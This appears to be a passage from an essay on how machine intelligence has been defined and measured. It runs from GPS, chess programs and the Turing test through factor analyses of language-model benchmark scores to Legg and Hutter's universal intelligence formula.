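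Some of this work remained useful. Ohlsson thinks heuristic search, in which a solver tries promising steps, evaluates the results and backs up when they look bad, is still central to what psychologists know about how people tackle unfamiliar problems. Means-ends analysis became a staple of automatic planning programs. Newell and his colleagues seem to have found one real component of a general capability and named it as if it were the whole capability.

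### Evans's analogies and McDermott's complaint

At about the same time, Thomas Evans, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program to answer a kind of IQ-test question: figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five? Suppose A shows a small triangle inside a large circle, B shows the circle alone, and C shows a small square inside a large diamond. Evans's program breaks each figure into its parts and records how they relate, such as which is inside or above which. It writes rules that turn A into B, here "remove the inner shape and keep the outer one". It then loosens each rule until the rule also turns C into one of the answers, and prefers the answer that preserves the most of the original rule, which in this example would be the diamond alone.

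The program solved questions from real tests, and its method was more interesting than the keyword matching Sanghi and Dowe's program would use forty years later. It compared relations between shapes, which is at least part of what a person does, and it could handle figures Evans had never seen if his list of relations covered them. But Evans supplied that list, and the program received each drawing as a coded description of points, lines and curves. As with GPS, a person had already largely decided which features of the problem could matter.

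Anyone who heard that a machine could "solve analogies" or was a "general problem solver" might expect more than these programs could do. The AI researcher Drew McDermott thought the field was fooling itself with such language. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) used the phrase "wishful mnemonics" for the habit of naming parts of a program after the abilities that programmers hoped to produce. A programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was meant to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling it something like G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could persuade anyone that G0034 does any understanding. He thought the General Problem Solver (GPS) should have had a name like "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher", which would have caused less excitement.

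A wishful name works as a written definition that nobody has argued for. If a project takes having a goal to mean having a routine called GOAL, its program has goals as soon as the programmer names the routine. McDermott admitted to making the same mistakes himself, as Ireson-Paine pointed out in a 2009 article on the paper. Another of these mistakes was to treat listing the shortcomings of a program's first version as equivalent to having written the second version, which discouraged other people from writing it.

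### Chess

In another 1958 paper, on chess programs, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They used "core" in almost exactly the sense used here. Their guess was reasonable, because good chess appears to need foresight, judgement and planning, the rules are exact, and the result is clear. The number of possible games also seemed to rule out winning by brute force. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

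Newell, Shaw and Simon built a chess program, called NSS after their initials, to simulate human players. Laird and Rosenbloom report that it never did remarkably well. The machines that eventually beat the best human players relied on examining huge numbers of positions.

A program of this kind considers each legal move, each reply, each answer to the reply, and so on to some depth. It then scores the final positions and works backwards, assuming that each side chooses its best move. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking six moves ahead (three by each player) means about 1.8 billion final positions. Alpha-beta pruning can greatly reduce the number that the program has to score. Suppose that White already has a move that guarantees an equal game. If the program finds that a second move lets Black win White's queen for nothing, it can reject that move without checking Black's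 other replies. If the program examines the best moves first, it scores only about 86,000 positions and still reaches the same decision.

In May 1997, thirty years later than Simon had forecast, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by three and a half games to two and a half. It used 480 purpose-built chips to examine up to 200 million positions a second, scoring them on thousands of features, such as the safety of the king. Its engineers had worked with grandmasters to prepare its openings.

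Deep Blue had not reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. It could not have played draughts, let alone proved a theorem, without extensive rebuilding. The 1958 claim relied on the unstated premise that a machine could never search enough positions to succeed without being selective in the way people are. The computer that ran the Logic Theorist performed about 15,000 operations a second, so the premise was safe at the time, but it became false as hardware improved. As in the earlier example of developers seeking a higher score, the chess-specific route eventually took far fewer resources than building a general capability.

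Some of the progress was clever but so narrow that it is hard to think of a use for it outside chess. When Newell and his colleagues analysed chess in the 1950s, they noticed that only between 4,000 and 5,000 different legal moves can arise. Laird and Rosenbloom describe how, twenty years later, a chance conversation about this fact led to a chip for a chess machine called Hitech. The chip stored all of these moves and tested them at the same time.

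The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists bred to study inheritance. In 1997 John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He also noted that chess programs depend on the game having relatively few possible moves at each turn. In Go, a player typically has about 250 moves, so looking six moves ahead produces some 240 trillion positions, and the methods that beat Kasparov were little use against strong Go players.

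Research on games also produced methods that work beyond a single game. Alpha-beta pruning works for any two-player game of this type, and at least four groups invented it independently. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a draughts program that adjusted its scoring of positions by playing, an early case of what is now called reinforcement learning. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, combined this kind of learning with search. Starting from only the rules, the same algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and beat the strongest programs in all three. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as its main opponent. DeepMind later adapted the method to find faster ways of multiplying matrices and to prove mathematical theorems.

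I would not count all of this in favour of chess, though.

The learning methods came mainly from draughts, backgammon and Go, and Go mattered because brute-force search had failed there. A network that AlphaZero had trained on chess could not play Go, so people had to apply the same training method to Go separately. McCarthy's complaint fits the hardware race well but fits the wider study of games rather badly. Although chess was a poor definition of intelligence, working on it was fairly good practice for people trying to build intelligent machines.

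### Turing's game and the programs that played it

Alan Turing proposed conversation as a test in 1950, before any of these programs existed. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to work out which is which. In Turing's first version, the players are a man and a woman, and a machine then takes the man's place. In what is now the standard version, the players are a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

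Conversation has an advantage over chess as a mark of intelligence because the interrogator can ask about almost anything. A chess machine can be built for one game, but Turing's interrogator might ask for a sonnet, then a sum, then a chess move. Turing argued that if people can't tell the machine from the human, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. He accepted that a machine might think in an unhuman way and lose the game, so he treated winning as a sufficient sign of intelligence but not a necessary one. He predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

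Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, published in 1966, was the first famous conversational program, and it showed that simple rules can sustain a short conversation. It searches each message for keywords and rearranges the sentence around them. If a user writes that they are unhappy, it might ask how long they have been unhappy. When it finds no keyword, it uses a stock phrase, such as a request to go on. Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, a shrewd choice because a therapist can turn every question back on the patient without seeming ignorant. Some users confided in the program despite its simplicity. Researchers now call the tendency to see understanding in such programs the "ELIZA effect".

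From 1991, the annual Loebner Prize contest rewarded the program that judges found most human. The organisers of the first contest limited each conversation to one topic. The winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation", so its irrelevant replies looked like whimsy, and half of the ten judges took it for a person. Some judges took a woman answering questions about Shakespeare for a machine because she knew too much. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, who had helped to oversee the event, argued in 1994 that the prize encouraged contestants to exploit such tricks, and that AI was too far from passing the full Turing test for a contest to be useful.

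In 2014 the program Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges at a London event that it was human by posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, a character that excused its gaps in knowledge and odd English. These programs all raised their scores by lowering the judges' expectations, a skill specific to the test.

### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that even perfect conversation would not settle whether a machine is intelligent. He imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour and storing them all in a machine. When the machine receives a message, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would converse as well as the programmers could, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies would belong to the people who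 wrote them.

Block knew that his machine was impractical. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, which implies about 2^1000, or 10^301, plausible conversations of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The usual objection is that nobody could build the machine, but Block's argument doesn't need it to exist. He wanted to show that the concept of intelligence involves how a system produces its behaviour, and a possible counterexample is enough for that. In the terms used earlier for Plato's featherless biped, Turing's test could be extensionally adequate without being intensionally adequate.

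The size of the table matters when judging actual machines. A machine of realistic size that could hold any conversation would have to work out most of its replies, because it couldn't have stored them. Shieber made an argument of this kind in 2007, and suggested that limiting the machine's size would rescue the test from Block's objection. But the argument assumes that the machine must be able to handle any conversation. If most interrogators ask about the weather and the other player's job, a program can prepare for those questions and never face the rest. How much a pass reveals therefore depends on what the interrogators ask, which a recent experiment recorded.

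### The 2025 result

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the standard version of the game with 126 undergraduates, then replicated the study with 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. An interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. Over 1,023 games, the median conversation had eight messages.

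They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 with two sets of instructions. In the shorter set, they told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules and some recent news. The longer set added a persona: a slightly nerdy, introverted nineteen-year-old who likes internet culture, usually replies in fewer than five words, never ends a sentence with a full stop and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. They chose this persona because it did best in a trial of five prompts and seven models. For comparison, they also tested an older model, GPT-4o, without the persona, and a version of ELIZA. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

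| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Under the usual rule, a machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance, and both models passed with the persona. Llama's pass among undergraduates is less secure because it rests on finding no significant difference from 50 per cent in 108 games. GPT-4.5 clearly beat chance in both groups. Interrogators in three-player games had detected earlier language models more than 90 per cent of the time.

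The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model. This is close to the coaching test that Cronbach and Meehl recommended, since nobody would expect an instruction to leave out full stops, for example, to improve the system's reasoning. The lowest scores also suggest that the test is a poor measure of reasoning. GPT-4o could write working programs and explain tax law, yet it did no better than ELIZA, a keyword matcher from the 1960s. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought it too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

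Interrogators mostly did not test the abilities Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They most often based their verdicts on style, such as a typo or a smooth flow of conversation. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see what would happen, or typed a phrase used to make language models disobey their instructions. They were also relatively accurate when they judged a player to be human for not knowing something.

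Jones and Bergen conclude that the game is fundamentally a test of humanlikeness. But they do not accept that the models passed through superficial tricks alone, because in each game the machine had to seem more human than an actual person. This defence seems too strong, because a machine can win a direct comparison on superficial cues if the judge attends to them. A perfect imitation of a person would win about half the time, so a score of 73 per cent means that interrogators relied on cues that the machine displayed more reliably than people did.

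They argue more convincingly that Llama and GPT-4.5 could take a short description of a character and keep it up through unscripted conversations with strangers. ELIZA's therapist needed hand-written rules, and Eugene Goostman's persona took its programmers years. Playing a part from a paragraph of instructions is a fairly general ability, even if this part was chosen to suit the test.

Conversation has also proved a better choice than chess in one respect. Turing chose it because it draws on almost every field, and training systems on human text did produce abilities in many fields, whereas Deep Blue's descendants only play chess. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists results for GPT-6 Astra, a later model in the same line as GPT-4.5, that include 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent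 on a test of operating a computer. Five minutes of small talk measures very few of the abilities such models have. When the society compares GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence, it cites evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game.

### Two accusations about moving the standard

Each of these episodes left people arguing about whether someone had changed the meaning of "intelligence" to suit themselves, though the arguments run in opposite directions.

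In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) accused AI researchers of a "bait-and-switch". They invoke the ordinary idea of an intelligent machine, which he describes as "AI as recognizable person", then redefine the term when presenting a design that leaves out most of the functions of a human mind without replacing them. He considers it legitimate to relax the constraints on how a machine may achieve intelligence, but not to lower the standard for what counts as having achieved it.

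That distinction is useful, and GPS shows how to apply it. Using a table of differences in place of whatever people do relaxes the means. Having a programmer write a new table for every task, and still calling the program general, lowers the standard. Yudkowsky makes a related criticism of early researchers who left out the senses. They might have asked what vision and hearing contribute to human thought and found a simpler substitute, but they assumed that the senses were irrelevant. (He traces such omissions partly to a hope that intelligence has a single simple essence.)

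The charge is less fair to the Logic Theorist, whose creators said what it could not do. "Recognizable person" is also a doubtful standard. GPT-4.5 with its persona was more recognisable as a person than most of the people it played against. A machine that made major scientific discoveries but had no personality would fail. The ordinary idea of an intelligent machine therefore also includes traits that merely correlate with intelligence.

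AI researchers complain that as soon as a machine can do something, critics decide that it never required intelligence. They call this the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described in 1979 how each success brought a chorus of critics saying that what the machine did wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet, a definition under which no machine could ever be intelligent.

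The critic researchers most often had in mind was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In 1965 he mocked the weak play of chess programs, and two years later he lost to one called Mac Hack, which delighted researchers. Dreyfus replied that he had only described how the programs of the time played, and had never said that a computer could not play chess. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he later argued that the attempt to produce general intelligence from rules and facts had failed. Neither his loss to Mac Hack nor the success of Deep Blue, which was good only at chess, refuted that view.

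Some critics do meet the earlier condition for a fair revision, by saying in advance what else the machine should be able to do. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program would beat every human at chess and do only that. He thought any program that strong would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. By 1996, when Deep Blue first took a game from Kasparov, Hofstadter could see that he had been wrong. He said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. His revision was fair, though it sounds like a blatant case of the AI effect, because he had published his expectation seventeen years earlier and Deep Blue could only play chess.

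## Whether test scores have one common cause

Distinguishing a core from a correlate assumes that success on many different tasks has a common cause. Boring inferred a common factor because people's scores on different tests correlate. Researchers now make the same inference about AI models, whose scores correlate even more strongly. The inference is weaker than it looks, because correlated scores can arise in several ways.

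### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks and found that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Marks in French and English correlated at 0.67, so they shared about 45 per cent of their variance (0.67 squared).

Spearman proposed that a single hidden variable, the general factor or g, causes part of every score. In modern notation, a person's score on test i is

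x_i = λ_i g + e_i

Here g is the person's level of the general factor, and λ_i, the test's loading, measures how strongly the test depends on g. The last term, e_i, covers everything else that affects the score, such as luck and skills specific to the test. The model assumes that these other influences are independent of g and of each other, so any correlation between two tests comes from g. If g and the scores have a variance of 1, tests i and j correlate at λ_i × λ_j. Spearman put the correlation between French and the general factor at about 0.88. French and English correlated at 0.67, which implies a loading of about 0.76 for English (0.67 / 0.88).

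The correlations between tests can show that this model is wrong. If four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the model predicts that the first two correlate at 0.72 and the last two at 0.42. The product of those correlations is 0.302, and pairing the tests in either of the other two possible ways gives the same product. If the products from real tests differ by more than chance allows, one factor isn't enough to explain the correlations. In this example, g accounts for 57.5 per cent of all the variation in scores, which is the average of the squared loadings.

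*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that people's scores on mental tests correlate at 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which general factors from independently built sets of tests correlated above 0.95, so the factor is not just a product of one choice of tests. The general factor also predicts how people do in education and at work.

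### Correlations without a common cause

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern in test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the pattern. The evidence for psychometric g is very strong, but the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that it does not imply psychological g.

Suppose the mind contains 100 independent elements, and each person is strong in some and weak in others. Each test uses 60 of the elements, picked at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 60. Any two tests will share 36 elements on average, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. With a dozen such tests, there is about an 80 per cent chance that no element is used in all of them, yet a factor analysis would find a strong general factor.

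Thomson's model can also pass Spearman's check. If one test uses a share p of the elements and another uses a share q, their correlation is √p × √q on average. These square roots play the same role as Spearman's loadings, so the products of correlations match here too, apart from chance variation in which elements the tests share. Nobody can tell from the correlations alone which of the two models is right.

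In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues described another way abilities could come to correlate, which they called mutualism. Abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow, as when a larger vocabulary helps a child follow a mathematics lesson. In a simplified version with ten abilities, each ends up at the limit it would reach alone plus 8 per cent of the final level of each of the other nine. If the limits are independent and equally variable, any two of the final levels correlate at about 0.58.

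The models predict different results when someone improves at one thing. In Spearman's model, practice that improves only the French-specific part of the score does not change the English score. Under mutualism, better French would eventually raise all the other abilities a little. In Thomson's model, strengthening one element would help on about 60 per cent of the tests. To choose between the models, researchers need to intervene on an ability or follow it over time.

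There is still a difference between a core and a correlate on Thomson's account, because a core may be a set of capabilities. In his model, the core would be the elements that many tests use, and a developer could still raise one score with a trick that doesn't work on other tests. But Thomson's argument does mean that we can't infer from a general factor that there is a single ingredient somebody could isolate and build.

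Factor analysis also works only on differences between people. Everyone with normal sight has a retina, so having one cannot correlate with anything among them, even though they need it to see. Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that most of the mind's machinery is likewise shared. If genes for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve each occurred independently in a fifth of the population, only one person in 3,125 would be born with a complete eye. Complex organs can therefore evolve only from parts that nearly everyone has, and what varies between people is comparatively superficial. This reasoning underlies Yudkowsky's comparison with pigeons and is why g may have little to do with what separates people from chimpanzees.

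The same limit applies to AI. Almost all large language models use one type of neural network, the transformer. Comparing these models cannot reveal what that design contributes equally to all of them.

### What factor analyses of AI models have found

Researchers apply the method to AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. The 12 tests covered knowledge, reading, mathematics and everyday reasoning. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance.

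They had also expected four narrower groups of abilities, taken from a theory of human intelligence, but a model with those four groups gave no interpretable solution. The data supported only one smaller factor, for knowledge and reading, alongside the general one.

The general factor may be stronger in language models than in people partly because of the tests. None of them tested spatial ability, and half had more than about 300 questions, so the scores contained little random error. But the average correlation among the six shortest tests was still 0.63.

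Later studies have repeated the exercise with other models and harder tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) uses 19 sets of reasoning puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) uses ten widely cited benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses data from July 2026 and includes four benchmarks that imitate paid work.

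| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance for the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% (of shared variance only) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

These percentages largely restate the average correlation, so they add little to it. If 12 tests all correlate with each other at 0.73, the first principal component (the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation) will always capture 75 per cent of it. Kearns's figure also leaves out variation specific to a single test, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

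Researchers also disagree on how many factors there are. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three and concluded that capabilities are not monolithic, but it had only 29 models for 27 tasks. Zhu cites another study that found eight factors among 60 models, and points out that the count depends on both the data and the rule for when to stop adding factors. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports that one component captures nearly 80 per cent of the variation and three capture about 97 per cent. One component could reasonably serve as a summary, though it might be worth keeping all three to predict a particular score.

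Zhu compared these two purposes. The standard rule gave only one factor, and the four work-related benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Zhu then hid each of those four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. Three factors predicted better than one, by an amount equal to about 4 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores. This small gain reversed with a different family of prediction methods, but it suggests that a single index leaves out some real information.

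Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using answers from more than 4,000 models to six benchmarks. They preferred a structure with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. When they re-ranked the models by the general factor alone, about 90 per cent of the top tenth stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1 per cent. Regressional Goodhart predicts this result for the very highest scorers.

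A general factor does not appear in every set of tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 language models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor accounted for only 47 per cent of the variance, and three factors fitted much better. How strictly a model refuses harmful requests had almost no correlation with how truthful it is (0.01). Companies can choose how strict to make a model, so these traits are not abilities in the usual sense. But the result shows that scores don't correlate just because they all come from language models.

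*AGC-Bench* (2026) found a general factor for creativity among 83 models that accounted for 82 per cent of the variance across six domains. It still accounted for 77 per cent after the researchers removed the variance that fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) could predict. They take this as evidence that creativity is more than reasoning. It may be, but controlling for one measure of reasoning does not control for everything that makes some models better than others at most things, such as size.

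### Size, release date and training data

Bigger models tend to score higher. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Size therefore accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variance in the general factor.

Kearns argues that the general factor is an illusion produced by model size. In a statistical model that let size influence several factors, the dominant factor split into three main ones, with 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. But Kearns got almost the same split, 41, 37 and 14 per cent, from a model that left size out and still rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped curve along which scores rise. The split therefore seems to come from the rescaling rather than from the information about size. When Kearns subtracted the effect of size from the scores, the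 average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as in people.

Even a factor that followed model size perfectly could be a real capability. People with more muscle can lift more, throw further and climb faster, and their strength is still real. Hardy and colleagues found that their general factor rose reliably with size, while most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly did. The factor specific to following instructions depended on how developers tuned the model after its initial training. Size seems to contribute to something broad, as we would expect if it helped cause a general capability.

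Release date is a more serious problem, because models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Suppose that two skills are unrelated, but companies improve both every year. If the yearly trend accounts for two thirds of the variation in each skill, their scores will correlate at 0.67, the same correlation Spearman found between French and English. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures.

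Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, so date leaves much of the factor unexplained. Zhu notes that the part that tracks release date includes real progress.

Krakauer reports that the first component of scores on four benchmarks accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when companies began to sell models trained to reason at length. The later figure comes from four models, too few to show that the general factor is declining, though the drop might mean that models are becoming more specialised. With four models on four tests, the first component would account for well over a third of the variance even if the scores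 were unrelated.

Krakauer also suggests that models' scores may correlate because the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Text common to all the models cannot explain why some score higher than others, so the suggestion is more plausible if some models were trained on more, or better, text. Thomson's elements would then correspond to the facts and procedures that a model picks up from its training data. A model with more of them would do better on nearly every test, even if it learned new things no faster. Ilić and Gignac leave this possibility open, and call what they found "artificial general ability" because it might be achievement rather than intelligence.

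### One capability or many that rise together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything.

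The best argument that test scores have one common cause is that language models trained only to predict the next word of largely unfiltered web text overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. One change in training improved performance on many tasks at once, which is much stronger evidence of a common cause than a correlation is. Epoch AI also found that benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlate almost as strongly (median 0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (median 0.79).

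One piece of evidence for the contingent world is a second, smaller component in the benchmark data. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks with software tools but relatively weak at vision and hard mathematics. This pattern matches Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and similar work, and without extra investment in mathematics, its models apparently did not become exceptional at it. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence because the component is barely distinguishable from noise. It gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training material, which they would have less reason to buy if improvement in one area reliably spread to the rest.

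To check whether test scores have one common cause, Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual test that no model has been trained for and seeing whether models' scores on it follow the general factor. Outsiders would struggle to judge which tests are unusual, because they don't know what the models were trained on. Tests that the best models do badly on also attract more attention than other tests.

Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to such a test when they gave up to ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, in which the solver works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and supplies the missing one. The scores barely correlated (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. This seems to count against the deep world, but the low correlation may reflect difficulty seeing the pictures rather than reasoning about them. On a search for hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from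 pictures alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. A combined score for all the tests in the study, most of which also had text versions, correlated at 0.86 with the general average.

Test scores probably have both a common cause and separate ones. Training on text improved many skills at once, but developers still pay to train particular skills. How widely improvement spreads may differ between training methods.

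### The argument against a single essence

In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky rejected the search for one principle behind intelligence, calling it "physics envy". Physicists had succeeded by finding simple laws beneath complicated events, and AI researchers hoped to do the same with logic, parallel processing or some other favourite. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was a "supersystem" of specialised parts that depend on each other, like a body. The heart supplies blood to all the other parts rather than helping with a particular task, such as running down prey, and a person without one would die, not just become slower or less specialised.

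Marvin Minsky had made a similar argument in *The Society of Mind* (1986), which describes a mind as a large collection of simple processes, none of them intelligent alone. On this view, a designer who asks which ingredient makes a system intelligent will probably leave out most of what it needs. Yudkowsky thought this had already happened. In his account, researchers tried one idea at a time and dropped it when it failed to produce a whole mind, so they reused almost none of the useful pieces, such as the self-modifying rules of Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO.

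As advice to engineers, this has aged badly in one respect. Yudkowsky expected designers to have to work out the parts and how they fit together. Developers of language models instead get a wide range of abilities by applying a fairly uniform training process to a fairly uniform network, so a simple recipe can evidently produce a complicated result.

The claim about how minds are organised may still be true. Evolution is a simple process that produced the heart and the retina, and training, which is also simple, could produce a network with thousands of specialised parts that nobody designed. A general factor would not be evidence against this. If most tasks need memory, attention and planning together, a weakness in any one of them will lower most scores, and the scores will correlate. Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, explains human g in roughly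 this way.

If the core has many parts, a test of one part can miss a system's crippling weakness in another, and a definition that reduces intelligence to a single essence will probably describe a correlate instead of the core.

### Replacing intelligence with generality

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop asking what lies behind the scores. They note that models' rankings on tests of abstract reasoning often differ from their rankings by users' preferences or on everyday tasks. They trace the trouble to two assumptions: that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence ("stability"), and that intelligence is a real hidden property that produces success ("realism"). They would keep only a third idea, "generality", which they define as a model's average performance over an environment of tasks:

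E_G(M) = E_{t~Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is model M's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution that sets how much each task counts. The definition requires no theory of the mind, so a hospital that knows what it will use a model for can weight the tasks accordingly without resolving the dispute between Spearman and Thomson.

The difficulty is in choosing Q. Suppose one model scores 0.9 on programming and 0.3 on medicine, while another scores 0.6 on both. If programming makes up 80 per cent of Q and medicine the rest, the first model wins by 0.78 to 0.60. If programming makes up only 20 per cent, it loses by 0.42 to 0.60. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but people will disagree about what the sample should represent, and a company can choose a Q that suits its product. Dhar and colleagues can fairly reply that a stated Q is at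 least open to criticism, whereas claims about "intelligence" often depend on the same choice without stating it.

Their argument that generality can do without the other two assumptions is less convincing. They imagine three engineers building robots for handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who believes in stability trains a robot only for handball and badminton, so it fails at polo. The engineer who believes in generality could also have left polo off the list. That engineer's robot succeeds by learning "a representation that transfers flexibly across all tasks". A shared representation that produces success at several sports is very close to the hidden property that realism assumes.

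Dhar and colleagues also want to know how success falls off as tasks get harder, since two models with the same average may fail on tasks of quite different difficulty. They measure generality in this sense as Γ = 1/S, where S is the spread of a model's successes along a scale of difficulty. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a smaller spread than one that solves every task up to difficulty 10, so its Γ is about 32 times as high even though it can do much less. Γ therefore makes sense only alongside a measure of how much the model can do.

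A model's average score on the tasks in Q is enough for a buyer who will use it on those tasks. Predicting whether it will succeed at a task outside Q, such as a kind of research that nobody has yet tried to automate, requires a claim about what caused its earlier successes.

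## Mathematical definitions: universal intelligence and optimisation power

Dhar and colleagues let users decide how much each task counts. Legg and Hutter's earlier *Universal Intelligence* (2007) tried to set these weights for everyone, by averaging performance over every task a computer could generate. It turned their informal definition, an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", into a formula.

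### Building the formula

An agent is anything that chooses actions. Its policy, written π, is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action. An environment, written μ, answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps track of how they land can learn to do better.

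Legg and Hutter define goals through rewards because they didn't want to assume that every agent understands language. A dog trainer does the same by rewarding the right behaviour. A chess game and a maze are then environments that give rewards for different things. The value of a policy π in an environment μ, written V_μ^π, is its expected total reward there. Legg and Hutter include only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1, so they don't have to choose how much to discount later rewards, a choice that would favour either quick agents or patient ones.

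For the "wide range of environments", they take all those that a computer program could describe. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, using Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on some chosen computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the universal intelligence of a policy is

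Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

This means multiplying the policy's value in each environment by the environment's weight and adding up the results.

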